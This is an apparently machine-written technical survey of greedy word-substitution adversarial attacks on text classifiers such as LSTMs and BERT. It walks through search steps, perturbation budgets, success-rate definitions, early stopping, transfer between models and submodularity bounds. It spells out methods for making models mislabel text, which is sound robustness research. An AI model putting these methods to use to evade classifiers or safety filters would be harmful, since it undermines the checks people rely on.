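# Greedy left-to-right word substitution attacks on text classifiers: early stopping, edit counts and perturbation budgets for long documents

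## Word substitution attacks and how they are scored

A word substitution attack replaces words in a text, one for one, until a text classifier mislabels it. The attacker looks for replacements close enough in meaning that a human reader would still give the text its original label. Researchers have run such attacks since about 2016, mostly to test how robust classifiers are. If one such swap makes a classifier label a positive film review as negative, the classifier has a weakness that ordinary test accuracy doesn't measure.

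A text classifier sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative for reviews, or world, sport, business and science for news. It computes a probability for each class and outputs the most probable one. For example, it might give a review a probability of 0.93 for positive and 0.07 for negative. An attack tries word substitutions to lower the positive probability, and with two classes the output changes once that probability drops below 0.5.

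Most published attacks on classifiers are untargeted, meaning that any wrong class counts as a success, whereas a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong class. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of an untargeted attack on BERT, a language model, which had been trained to label film reviews. The model rated "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but changing "film" to "films" made the rating positive.

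### The four parts of an attack

*TextAttack* (2020), the paper behind a Python library of the same name, breaks every attack into a goal function, a transformation, a set of constraints and a search method. The goal function checks whether the attack has succeeded, and an untargeted attack succeeds when the label becomes wrong. The transformation proposes replacements for a word. The constraints rule out replacements that would damage the meaning or grammar, or change too much of the text. The search method determines which words to change, in what order, and which of the remaining replacements to keep.

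The main subject here is the search method, along with one constraint, the limit on how much of the text may change. A search is necessary because there are too many combinations of replacements to try them all. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) point out in *Searching for a Search Method* that a text of W words with T possible replacements for each has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions. With ten replacements per word, a 20-word review has more than 10^20 of them, and for a 215-word review the number has 224 digits. Every practical attack therefore takes shortcuts, and the simplest is to go through the words in reading order and decide on each one before moving to the next.

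The other parts can affect the results more than the search does. Yoo and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews with ten versions of the search while holding the permitted replacements fixed, and success rates ranged from about 30% to 47%. When they kept a single search and changed the source of the replacements and the checks on them, it succeeded on 34%, 54% or 92% of the reviews.

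That makes many published comparisons hard to interpret. TextFooler had a higher reported success rate than an older attack that used a genetic algorithm, and readers could easily attribute this to its search method. Morris and colleagues found that the difference came from TextFooler's looser constraints, and that the older search did better when both attacks had the same constraints. For this reason, TextAttack's documentation, which covers 16 published attacks, now advises against comparing them in their default form.

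### Candidate sets and constraints

The candidate set of a word is the list of replacements that an attack may use for it. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, describe the usual sources. The first is WordNet, a database that lists synonyms for each sense of an English word. The second is a word embedding, a table that gives every word a vector. Words used in similar ways have vectors that are close together, so an attack can use a word's nearest neighbours as candidates. The third is a masked language model such as BERT, which predicts which words could fill a given position.

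TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), illustrates how constraints narrow the candidate list. It starts with up to 50 nearest neighbours of a word and keeps those whose word vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the original's (1 means that the vectors point the same way). It then drops every candidate whose part of speech differs from the original's, so a noun can replace only a noun. Finally, it puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and compares the old and new versions using a sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into one vector. It drops the candidate if the two sentence vectors are too far apart. TextFooler leaves stop words such as "the" and "when" unchanged. Many attacks also allow each position to change only once.

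Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 replacements made by PWWS, an attack that uses WordNet, and found that only about 20% matched the sense of the original word. In their example, "I highly recommend it", WordNet lists both "commend", which fits, and "urge", which belongs to a different sense of "recommend". Embeddings and masked language models did worse. Among 30 candidates for a word, the average number of true synonyms in the right sense was 0.22 for the embedding and 0.08 for BERT filling in a blank. The test counted only WordNet synonyms, so it probably missed some acceptable replacements, but far too few to close the gap.

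Tighter constraints make attacks much less successful. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning of a text. The average rating was 3.28, where 4 means "agree". They then raised the similarity thresholds to match human judgment and added a grammar checker, but kept the search the same. The success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

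The problem persists. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked ten volunteers to label reviews that five recent attacks had altered. For single-sentence film reviews, the volunteers agreed with the original label only 63% to 70% of the time, depending on the attack. Some attacks that the literature counts as successful therefore changed the text's meaning, or at least made it unclear. The same caveat applies to the success rates in the experiments below.

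### What the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in how much of the target classifier they can inspect. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model and can compute gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to a small change at each word. With soft-label access, the attacker submits texts and gets back class probabilities. With hard-label access, the attacker gets back only the predicted label. The term "black-box" covers both soft-label and hard-label access, so it doesn't specify whether an attack needs class probabilities.

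The greedy searches covered here normally use the classifier's probabilities. To choose the most damaging replacement for a word, the attacker must know how much each candidate lowers the probability of the correct class, and the label alone gives no information about this until it changes. Guo and colleagues note that most commercial services don't return confidence scores, which is why much recent work has moved to attacks that use only labels.

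Hard-label attacks often replace words at random until the label flips, then put original words back or look for closer substitutes. The number of changed words therefore falls after the label flips, whereas in a greedy search it rises from zero. Guo and colleagues tested hard-label attacks against BERT on long film reviews, allowing 400 requests per review. Four earlier attacks ended with between 14% and 23% of the words changed, compared with 4.2% for the group's own method, which samples combinations of positions.

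### The texts and the classifiers

Four English datasets recur throughout this literature.

| Dataset | Texts and labels | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| MR | single sentences from film reviews, positive or negative | 20 |
| AG News | title and summary of a news story, four topics | 43 to 44 |
| Yelp | reviews of businesses, positive or negative | 152 to 157 |
| IMDB | full film reviews, positive or negative | 208 to 215 |

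The lower AG News figure and the higher IMDB figure come from Jin and colleagues. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, give 44 for AG News and 208 for IMDB. These small differences probably reflect how each team split text into words, or which texts it sampled. Guo and colleagues were still using the same four datasets in July 2026.

The classifiers have changed more. The founding experiments attacked convolutional networks (CNNs), which process a text through short sliding windows, and LSTMs, which process it word by word and retain information from earlier words. Attacks on BERT followed from about 2019, and recent work adds larger language models. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, ran a greedy attack on a Llama 3 classifier of IMDB reviews with no cap on the number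 of changed words. It succeeded on 98% of the reviews and changed 7% of the words on average. Liang and colleagues' attack, limited to 100 requests per text, succeeded on only 3.9% of Yelp reviews against a version of Qwen2.5 trained for the task. The two results differ in dataset, model and attack, so they can't rank the models, but they show that a success rate means little without the limits placed on the attack.

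### Counting changes

Substitution never adds or removes a word, so the original and attacked texts have the same length n and line up position by position. The edit count K is the number of positions at which they differ, also called the Hamming distance, and the perturbation rate is K/n. Three changed words are 15% of a 20-word review and 1.4% of a 215-word one. A perturbation budget limits either the number of changed words (K ≤ k) or their share of the text (K/n ≤ ρ). In long texts, these two kinds of limit allow very different numbers of edits.

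Papers usually report an average perturbation rate, but they don't all average over the same texts. Belde and colleagues average over successful attacks only, as do Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025) in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) defines the rate as a mean over the whole test set. Counting only successes leaves out the texts on which the attack failed, and those are often the ones where a greedy search changed the most words before it ran out of substitutions to try.

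Multiplying an average rate by the average length also doesn't give the average edit count. If an attack changes four words in a 20-word review and four in a 200-word review, the rates are 20% and 2%, which average 11%. The average length is 110 words, so multiplying gives about 12 changed words per review, three times the true average of four.

The query count is the number of times the attack runs the target classifier on a text. It is a proxy for cost and running time. Longer texts need more queries because they have more words to test. Against BERT, TextFooler averaged 166 queries on MR and 1,134 on IMDB, where texts are longer. Both Yoo et al. and Belde et al. average queries over successful attacks only.

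### Counting successes

Two figures describe how often an attack works. The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts whose predicted label changes from right to wrong. Attacks normally skip texts that the classifier already gets wrong, so the denominator of this rate varies with the classifier. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack.

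Suppose a test set holds 100 reviews. The classifier labels 90 correctly, and the attack flips 45 of those. Dividing by the 90 reviews attacked gives a success rate of 50%. Dividing by all 100 gives 45%. Accuracy under attack is also 45%, because 90 − 45 = 45 reviews are still right. (That the last two figures agree is an accident of the numbers chosen.) When the denominator is the texts attacked, the measures fit together in one formula:

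accuracy under attack = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Here that is 0.90 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.45.

Published results show how much the two denominators can differ. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* describes an attack on an LSTM using 200 MR reviews. The attack, DeepWordBug, misspells words instead of substituting synonyms, but the scoring is the same. The classifier got 43 reviews wrong before the attack, which flipped 128 of the other 157. Gidatkar and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on 100 short texts from SST-2, another set of film-review sentences. BERT labelled only 48 of them correctly before the attack, which flipped 45 of those.

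| Case | Texts | Correct at first | Flipped | Success, of texts attacked | Success, of all texts | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 100 | 90 | 45 | 50% | 45% | 45% |
| LSTM on MR | 200 | 157 | 128 | 81.5% | 64% | 14.5% |
| BERT on SST-2 | 100 | 48 | 45 | 93.75% | 45% | 3% |

The attack flips the same number of texts out of the same total in the first and last rows, yet one success rate is 50% and the other is 93.75%. Gidatkar and colleagues' paper contains both definitions of success rate. An early formula divides by the whole test set, and a later one divides by the texts the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. The 93.75% they report uses the later formula.

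Dividing by the number of texts attacked is more common. Belde and colleagues divide the drop in accuracy by the original accuracy, which is equivalent. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) reports that TextFooler cut one classifier's accuracy from 93.36% to 6.59%, and gives the success rate as 92.94%. Dividing by all texts would have given 86.77%. The difference is modest because the classifier was accurate before the attack, and it grows as the original accuracy falls. If a paper doesn't state its denominator, readers can calculate both rates from the accuracies before and after the attack.

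## Left-to-right greedy substitution with early stopping

The search goes through a text in reading order. It is greedy because it takes the best option at each word, even if another might work better later. With early stopping, it stops as soon as the classifier gets the modified text wrong.

### The steps

The attacker starts with a text of n words, its correct label, a candidate set for each word and a target classifier that returns probabilities.

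1. Query the classifier on the original text and note the probability of the correct label. If the classifier already gets the text wrong, skip it.
2. Go to the first word.
3. Put each candidate for this word into the text in turn, leaving all other words as they currently stand, and query the classifier on each version.
4. Find the version with the lowest probability for the correct label. If it is lower than the current probability, keep that replacement. Otherwise keep the original word.
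5. If the classifier now outputs a wrong label, stop and return the text.
6. Otherwise go to the next word and repeat from step 3. If no words remain, or the perturbation budget has run out, the attack has failed.

The attack chooses each replacement using text that already contains the earlier ones. It never revises those earlier choices, even if one turns out to be unnecessary.

A complete pass over n words with c candidates per word takes about n × c queries. With ten candidates per word, a 20-word review takes 200 queries and a 215-word review takes 2,150. Early stopping reduces this number, because a search that succeeds at word 40 has made only about 400 queries. The full greedy search tries every replacement at every position before each change, so each change takes about as many queries as an entire left-to-right pass. Five changes to the 215-word review would take about 10,650 queries.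 A ranked greedy search that scores each word with one query needs 215 queries for the ranking and ten for each word it then replaces, or 265 for five changes.

The left-to-right search tends to change many words because step 4 accepts any replacement that lowers the probability, however slightly. If most words have a synonym that does this, the edit count is close to the number of words the search has visited.

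### A six-word example

Suppose a two-class classifier gives a six-word text a score of 1.9, and the label flips when the score falls below 0. The best replacement for each word lowers the score by a fixed amount, regardless of which other words are replaced.

| Word | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Score after each edit, going forward | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 | −0.2 | – | – |
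| Score after each edit, going backward | – | – | – | −0.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The forward pass changes words 1, 2 and 3, which together lower the score by only 0.6. Changing word 4 then takes it below 0, so the attack succeeds with four edits. The backward pass starts at word 6 and also succeeds at word 4, after three edits. The best choice is to change words 4 and 6, which lowers the score by 2.4 to −0.5. No single change is enough, so two edits is the minimum.

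The three small changes at the start cause the whole problem. If the attacker accepted only replacements that lower the score by at least 0.5, the left-to-right pass would skip them, change words 4 and 6, and finish with the minimum of two edits. But the attacker doesn't know the right cut-off in advance. With a cut-off of 1.0, the search would change only word 4, and the attack would fail with the score at 0.4.

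Real classifiers are less tidy, because the effect of one replacement often depends on the others.

### Choosing replacements from gradients

The early-stopping loop goes back at least to 2016, when Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, attacked an LSTM that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. Their algorithm selected and replaced one word at a time, checked the label after each replacement, and stopped when the label changed.

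The attack had white-box access, so it could choose a replacement from gradients instead of querying the classifier on each candidate. The LSTM received each word as a vector of 128 numbers. For each number, the sign of the gradient shows whether raising it would raise or lower the score of the current label. Using only these signs, the attack searched a dictionary of 10,000 words for the one whose vector differed from the original word's in the score-lowering direction on the most numbers.

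The attack flipped the labels of all of the about 2,000 reviews it was run on. It changed an average of 9.18 words per review, roughly 13% of the average review length of 71.06 words.

However, the group had trained the classifier on these reviews. The LSTM labelled all of them correctly before the attack, but only 78.21% of reviews it hadn't seen. The paper gives no edit count for those unseen reviews, and the average could be higher or lower than 9.18.

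The attack also had no constraint to preserve a review's meaning. In the paper's example, "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" becomes "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". Such replacements were likely because the rule searched the whole dictionary and compared only directions, so it could choose a word with a very different meaning. Papernot and colleagues left grammar and meaning to future work. Restricted to real synonyms, the attack would probably have needed more edits, and it would have failed on some reviews.

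The order in which the attack changes words is also unclear, because the published algorithm gives no rule for selecting them. It may have worked from left to right, but the paper doesn't establish this. The figure of 9.18 therefore shows that an LSTM of that period could fail after a modest number of unrestricted changes, but it doesn't measure how many extra changes are needed when working in reading order.

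### Carrying each change forward

The left-to-right order is explicit in MORPHEUS, an attack that Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020) introduced in *It's Morphin' Time!* They wanted to test how language models handle the English of second-language speakers and of dialects such as African American Vernacular English. Word endings in these varieties often differ from those of Standard English, so MORPHEUS changes only inflections, the forms of a word that mark tense, number and so on. For example, it turns "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" into "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?"

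MORPHEUS goes through a sentence in order and considers only nouns, verbs and adjectives. For each one, it queries the model on the word's other inflected forms, usually fewer than five. It substitutes the form that most increases the model's loss, a measure of how far the output is from the correct answer, and keeps the original word if no form raises the loss. Because the root stays the same, the sentence usually keeps its meaning. Crowd workers judged about 92% of a sample of altered sentences at least somewhat likely to mean the same as the originals.

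The search ends when the model's score on the text drops to zero. For a classifier, whose answer is either right or wrong, this would mean stopping at the first wrong label. The rule is much stricter for question answering and machine translation, the tasks on which Tan and colleagues tested MORPHEUS. They scored answers by F1, which measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct one. A model that gives half of the right answer still scores above zero, so the search continues.

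If the forward pass ends without reaching zero, MORPHEUS runs again on the reversed text. Tan and colleagues added this second pass because a greedy search can get stuck when an early choice looks best at the time but leaves no good options later. The second pass can succeed where the first failed, but it doesn't reduce the edit count of an attack that has already succeeded. In the six-word example, the forward pass succeeds with four edits, so a search with this rule would not run the backward pass, which needs only three.

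Tan and colleagues also tested how much it helps to carry each change forward. The sequential version of MORPHEUS tests each word in a sentence that already contains the earlier changes. The parallel version tests each word separately in the original sentence, then makes all the winning changes together. It can be much faster because the attacker can test all the words at once, but it can't stop after the first few edits because it produces no partly changed sentences.

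They compared the two on SpanBERT, a BERT variant they had trained to answer questions, and on a large English-to-French translation model. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.

| Model and test | Before the attack | After sequential changes | After parallel changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT, answerable questions (F1) | 88.52 | 69.47 | 74.38 |
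| SpanBERT, all questions (F1) | 87.71 | 73.26 | 76.64 |
| Transformer-big, translation (BLEU) | 43.16 | 20.57 | 20.85 |

On answerable questions, sequential changes lowered the model's score by 19 points and parallel changes lowered it by 14. Inflections that look harmful individually don't always combine well, and the sequential version accounts for this by testing each one with the earlier changes in place. On translation, the two versions are nearly equal. The BLEU scores give a relative drop of 52.3% for the sequential version and 51.7% for the parallel version, although the same table lists the sequential drop as 56.25%. The advantage of carrying changes forward therefore depends on the task, and the comparison did not include a classifier.

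Liu, Lu and colleagues later reran the search in MORPHEUS, which they call "sequential greedy substitution", in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021). They used texts of 10 to 100 words and counted an attack as failed if it changed more than 25% of the words. On question answering, the search averaged only 31 to 33 queries per text and pushed the score to zero in 11% to 18% of cases, depending on the model. On translation, it averaged 53 to 55 queries and succeeded in 38% to 44% of cases. The query counts are low mainly because the candidate sets are small.

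Liu and colleagues then kept the inflections but used a search that can also undo or replace earlier changes. Against BERT on answerable questions, success rose from 18% to 25%, and the average number of queries rose from 32 to 49. The sequential search had therefore missed some successful combinations of inflections because it could not revise its earlier choices.

### Choosing before the rest of the text arrives

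MORPHEUS visits words in reading order but queries the model on the complete text each time, so its choice for the third word reflects how that word interacts with the rest of the sentence. By contrast, Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, chose each replacement without knowing the words that followed.

One left-to-right attack uses the state of a recurrent network such as an LSTM, which is the list of numbers that stores information about the input processed so far. With white-box access, the attacker can compute which small change to the current input would push the state away from the path it would take on the original text. This calculation needs only the current input and state, so the attack makes a single pass and its computation grows in proportion to the length of the input. In principle, it could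 alter a live signal such as speech.

Text requires an extra step, because the calculation gives a vector that usually doesn't correspond to any word. Deka and colleagues used the language model GPT-2 and a part-of-speech tagger to find words that were similar to the original and fitted the four words before it. From the top 20, they kept the words that lay in the damaging direction and chose the one closest to the original.

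They tried this on an LSTM that labelled IMDB reviews with 82.7% accuracy. The paper shows two altered reviews and gives no success rate. In the first, changing nine of 66 words moves the classifier from 99.99% confidence that the review is negative to 97.88% confidence that it is positive. But the changes turn "this film is really bad" into "this film is really fantastic", which a human reader might well label differently too. The example shows little more than that single-pass replacement is possible on text.

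The evidence is better for numerical inputs, where the attack doesn't have to find a real word. One recurrent network read images of handwritten digits row by row. Small changes to the pixels, made as each row arrived, cut its accuracy from 96% to 30%. For one signal in a simpler task, Deka and colleagues also compared the step-by-step attack with one that planned its changes over the whole sequence. Both made the network predict the wrong class with more than 94% confidence. Not knowing the later inputs made little difference in that case, but we can't tell from one signal whether the same would hold for reviews.

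The single-pass attack has no rule for stopping when the label flips, and such a rule would be unreliable. Halfway through a review, the network's output depends only on the first half, and words the attacker hasn't seen yet could change the label back. Early stopping works for MORPHEUS and the algorithm above because they query the classifier on the full text.

### Two meanings of "optimal"

An attack can be optimal in two senses. In the first, it does the most damage possible within a fixed budget:

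maximise the loss on x′, subject to K(x, x′) ≤ k

Here x is the original text, x′ is the altered text, K is the number of edits and k is the maximum number allowed. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) state the attacker's problem this way in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, but use the probability of a chosen wrong class instead of the loss.

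In the second sense, an optimal attack changes as few words as possible while still causing an error:

minimise K(x, x′), subject to the classifier labelling x′ wrongly

Papernot and colleagues start from a version of this problem in which the attacker wants the smallest change that alters the label. Finding the exact solution is often impractical, so they settle for an approximate one.

Left-to-right search with early stopping is optimal in neither sense, for two separate reasons. Early stopping keeps the attack from reaching the largest possible loss. In the six-word example, the forward pass stops with a score of −0.2. Continuing to the end would change all six words and bring the score to −1.5, the lowest available. Stopping early is still sensible for an attacker who only needs a wrong label, because it saves two edits.

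Substituting words in a fixed order doesn't guarantee the fewest possible edits. The forward pass needs four edits when two would be enough. Early stopping can't remove the extra edits because the search has already changed the first three words by the time it reaches word 4.

The two senses are easy to confuse because many papers state one goal for the attack but stop the search by a different criterion. Tan and colleagues define their goal as maximising the loss, with no limit on the number of edits, yet MORPHEUS stops as soon as the model fails completely. Its edit count is the number of changes the search made before stopping, so it is only an upper bound on the number needed to make the model fail completely.

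In the example, taking the largest reduction first gives the minimum number of edits, which is two. It always gives the minimum when the effects of replacements are additive. The effects are not additive in real classifiers, and there is a guarantee of how close a greedy search gets to the best result only for some restricted kinds of model.

### Where the search stops

Stopping at the first wrong label is still common. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) describes a greedy attack that changes one word, then more, until the prediction reverses. The attack in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) ranks the words first, so it doesn't follow reading order, but it also stops when the label changes. It also stops if the altered text becomes too dissimilar to the original.

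An attack that stops as soon as the label flips often leaves the classifier with low confidence in the wrong label. The score hadn't crossed the decision boundary before the last replacement, so it can't end up further past the boundary than that replacement moved it. If the score in the six-word example is the log of the ratio of the two class probabilities, the classifier starts out 87% confident in the correct label and gives the wrong label a probability of only 55% after the left-to-right pass. With more than two classes, the winning probability can be even lower. A news classifier with four topics can output a wrong topic at barely above 25%, as long as the other three are lower.

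Some attacks continue until the wrong class reaches a set probability. *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* (2018), by Kuleshov and colleagues, used a full greedy search that stopped when the target class reached a probability of 0.7, or failed once it had replaced half of the words. Lei and colleagues also used a threshold of 0.7, but limited replacements to 20% of the words. In the six-word example, a threshold of 0.7 requires a score of about −0.85 or lower, which changes the edit counts.

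| Search | Edits to flip the label | Wrong-class probability at the flip | Edits to reach 0.7 | Wrong-class probability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 4 | 55% | 6 | 82% |
| Backward pass | 3 | 71% | 3 | 71% |
| Fewest edits | 2 | 62% | 3 | 71% |

The threshold adds two edits to the forward pass and none to the backward pass, because the last edit of the backward pass happened to be large. Edit counts from attacks with different stopping rules are therefore not directly comparable, even if the attacks are otherwise identical.

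The difference may be small for some classifiers. Kuleshov and colleagues print 17 altered texts with the classifier's confidence before and after. In 16 of them, the wrong class ends between 82% and 100%, well above the threshold of 0.7. The other, a spam email, never flips and ends at 68% spam. If these examples are typical, a single replacement often raised confidence in the wrong class from below the threshold to far above it, and a search that stopped at the flip would sometimes have ended at the same text. However, the group presumably chose which examples to print, and one of Lei and colleagues' examples ends at 77%, much closer to the threshold.

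Anyone reproducing such an attack should check which probability the threshold applies to. Kuleshov and colleagues raise the probability of a target class to 0.7. The same number appears in TextAttack's version of the attack, but the goal there is untargeted and depends on the original class losing probability. Requiring the original class to fall below 0.7 would be a far weaker condition than requiring the wrong class to rise above it.

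A larger margin matters most when the classifier may not score the final text exactly as it did during the attack, for example because its output is slightly random. Lei and colleagues left 5% dropout on in their convolutional network while attacking it, so each query set a random part of the network's internal values to zero. They found that this noise could hide the effect of a single replacement. With such a classifier, a text that has only just crossed the boundary might get its correct label back on the next query.

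The same problem arises when an attacker builds a text against one model and uses it against another. The models have different decision boundaries, so a text that just crosses the first model's boundary may fall well short of the second's. Liu and colleagues measured this transfer on IMDB reviews for two searches that stopped at the first success, neither of them left-to-right. BERT correctly labelled 77% to 81% of the reviews that had fooled a BiLSTM (an LSTM that reads in both directions), and the BiLSTM correctly labelled 79% to 83% of those that had fooled BERT. Before any attack, the two models had accuracies of about 91% and 89%, so most of the loss in accuracy didn't transfer.

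The attacks transferred better on SST-2, where the texts are single sentences, but the second model still classified 59% to 69% of them correctly. The attacks had changed 8% to 9% of the words in SST-2, compared with about 4% in the IMDB reviews. Changing more of the words might explain the stronger transfer, but the datasets also differ in other ways.

The attack with the 0.7 threshold produced texts that transferred moderately well. On Yelp reviews, three word-level models had accuracies of 88% to 95% before the attack and 63% to 77% on texts made to fool one of the other two. That drop is larger than the one Liu and colleagues found on IMDB, as one would expect if a wider margin helps. But Kuleshov and colleagues also allowed changes to half of the words and attacked different models, so the threshold may not explain the difference. Neither group isolated its effect by varying the stopping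 rule while keeping the rest of the attack fixed.

MORPHEUS stops at a score of zero, a demanding condition. Its changes are much less effective against another model. Sentences made to fool BERT lowered SpanBERT's F1 on all questions from 87.71 to 82.49, a little over a third of the drop from attacking SpanBERT directly, which lowered it to 73.26.

Some attacks rely on transfer between models. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* runs its search on a surrogate, a model that the attacker queries in place of the target, and stops when the surrogate's label changes. Stopping there keeps the edit count low, but the altered text may only just fool the surrogate, and the target may still label it correctly.

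## How many extra words a fixed order changes

To count the extra words that a left-to-right search changes, we need to know the smallest number of changes that would have been enough. A computer can often find that number for a single sentence by trying every combination, but it usually can't for a long review, so most experiments compare one search with a more thorough one.

### The fewest-edits problem

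Let S be a set of positions in a text, and let f(S) be the highest wrong-class score that an attacker can reach by changing only words at those positions. The label flips when the score reaches a threshold τ, such as a probability of 0.5 with two classes. The fewest-edits problem is:

minimise |S|, subject to f(S) ≥ τ

Let |S| be the number of positions in S, and let K* be the smallest |S| for which f(S) can reach τ. Lei and colleagues study the fixed-budget version described earlier, which maximises f(S) subject to |S| ≤ k. An attacker who could solve that version could also find K* by trying k = 1, 2, 3, … until the best score reaches τ.

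Lei and colleagues proved that the fixed-budget version is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size, which here is the number of words. The proof uses the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. In the corresponding attack, each word contributes one number to a total, and its only replacement contributes zero. The wrong-class score is highest when the total equals the target. If the numbers are 3, 5, 8 and 12 and the target is 15, the attacker has to replace the words that contribute 5 and 8. The solution is easy to find with four words, but each additional word doubles the number of combinations.

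The same construction shows that finding the fewest edits is NP-hard. If the label flips only when the total exactly equals the target, the attacker has to solve subset sum just to find out whether any attack can succeed.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and many texts may be much easier. If each replacement has a fixed effect regardless of the others, as in the six-word example, the attacker only has to sort the words by effect. Gradient attacks make a similar assumption. They estimate each replacement's effect from the gradient at the original text, then add up the estimates as if the replacements didn't interact. This is fast, but the estimates are poor, partly because the vectors of two synonyms can be far apart. When Lei and colleagues attacked a CNN classifier of Yelp reviews and allowed changes to 20% of the words, a gradient attack succeeded on 9.1% of the reviews, compared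 with 45.0% for a full greedy search with the same candidates.

Checking by brute force that an attack used the fewest possible edits is practical only for short texts. Suppose each word has ten candidate replacements and an attacker has flipped the classification of a 20-word review with three edits. Showing that two edits wouldn't have been enough takes 19,200 queries. For a 215-word review flipped with five edits, showing that four wouldn't have been enough takes about 870 billion queries.

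### Diminishing returns and the 1 − 1/e guarantee

Greedy search comes with a guarantee if f has diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. Changing a given word must help at least as much when the attacker has changed few other words as when the attacker has changed those and more. Formally, for all sets of positions X and Y with X contained in Y, and for every position e outside Y:

f(X ∪ {e}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {e}) − f(Y)

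If this holds, a full greedy search that changes k positions reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best score available with k changes. At any step, adding all k positions of the best set to those already changed would close the gap between the current score and the best one. With diminishing returns, the separate gains from those positions add up to at least the whole gap, so at least one of them closes 1/k of it or more. The greedy search picks the largest gain available, so each step also closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap remains, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%.

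The guarantee applies to the score within a fixed budget, so it doesn't ensure that the label flips. Suppose the wrong class starts with a probability near 0 and the best five edits would raise it to 0.7. Five greedy steps can miss up to 33% of that increase, so the search is only certain to reach about 0.47. The guarantee also assumes that each greedy step reconsiders the earlier replacements, because f(S) is defined using the best combination of replacements at all the positions in S. In practice, a full greedy search leaves the earlier replacements as they are.

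Left-to-right search has no such guarantee, even when returns diminish. In a 100-word text, for example, changing the last word alone might flip the label, while each of the other 99 words has a replacement that lowers the correct-class score slightly. The search then changes all 100 words when one would have been enough, and it fails if the budget is 99. The ratio of edits to K* grows without limit as such texts get longer, so no fixed multiple of K* limits the edit count.

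For the fewest-edits problem, full greedy search has a separate, logarithmic bound. The reasoning is the same, except that the best set now has K* positions and the gap is the distance to the threshold. Each step closes at least 1/K* of what remains. The search therefore comes within a small distance ε of the threshold after at most this many edits, rounded up:

K* × ln((τ − f(∅)) / ε)

Here f(∅) is the score of the original text. If the score starts at 0, must reach 0.5, and two edits are enough, the greedy search gets within 0.01 of the threshold after at most eight edits. If the minimum is five edits, the bound is 20. These bounds are loose, at about four times the minimum, and the final 0.01 may take another edit unless the score moves only in steps of that size.

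### Where the theorems apply

Lei and colleagues set out to prove that f is submodular for two simplified kinds of neural network. One is a CNN in which each filter scores every window of words and passes on only its highest score. The network then adds up these maximum scores, each multiplied by a weight. The theorem assumes that:

- the windows don't overlap;
- all the final weights are zero or positive;
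- the network has no dropout and no softmax, the step that converts scores to probabilities;
- no allowed replacement lowers the response of any filter.

Each additional replacement adds less because a filter passes on only its largest output. Once one replacement has raised that maximum, another can raise it less.

This reasoning works for windows of one word. The proof treats longer windows as essentially the same, but that is true only if the attacker changes a whole window at a time. Suppose a filter's maximum is 1, another two-word window scores 0, and replacing either of its words adds 0.8 to its score. The first replacement leaves the maximum at 1 and the second raises it to 1.6, so the second replacement adds more to the maximum than the first.

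The other theorem covers a recurrent network whose state is a single number. The weights that carry the state forward and produce the output must be positive. The activation function, which the network applies at each step, must never decrease and must be concave, so that equal increases in its input have less and less effect. Among common activation functions, ReLU isn't concave, and sigmoid and tanh are concave only for positive inputs.

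The group's experiments used different networks, an LSTM with a state of 512 numbers and a CNN with three-word windows and dropout switched on. The theorems give a reason why greedy search might do well, but they don't guarantee its performance against these classifiers.

### A counterexample in BERT

Liu and colleagues found that BERT can violate diminishing returns with two replacements. They took a text that a version trained on IMDB confidently labelled positive, and measured the model's probability of "negative" with and without the substitutes "cinema" and "get".

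| Text | Probability of "negative", in millionths | Gain from adding "get" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.32 | – |
| With "get" | 27.24 | 2.92 |
| With "cinema" | 26.64 | – |
| With "cinema" and "get" | 31.41 | 4.77 |

The gain from "get" is 63% larger once "cinema" is in the text. If returns diminished, it would be the same or smaller.

The group then tested 100 texts from each of three datasets, using a CNN for AG News, a BiLSTM for SST-2 and BERT for IMDB. Only one of the 300 texts had a submodular objective, and it came from SST-2.

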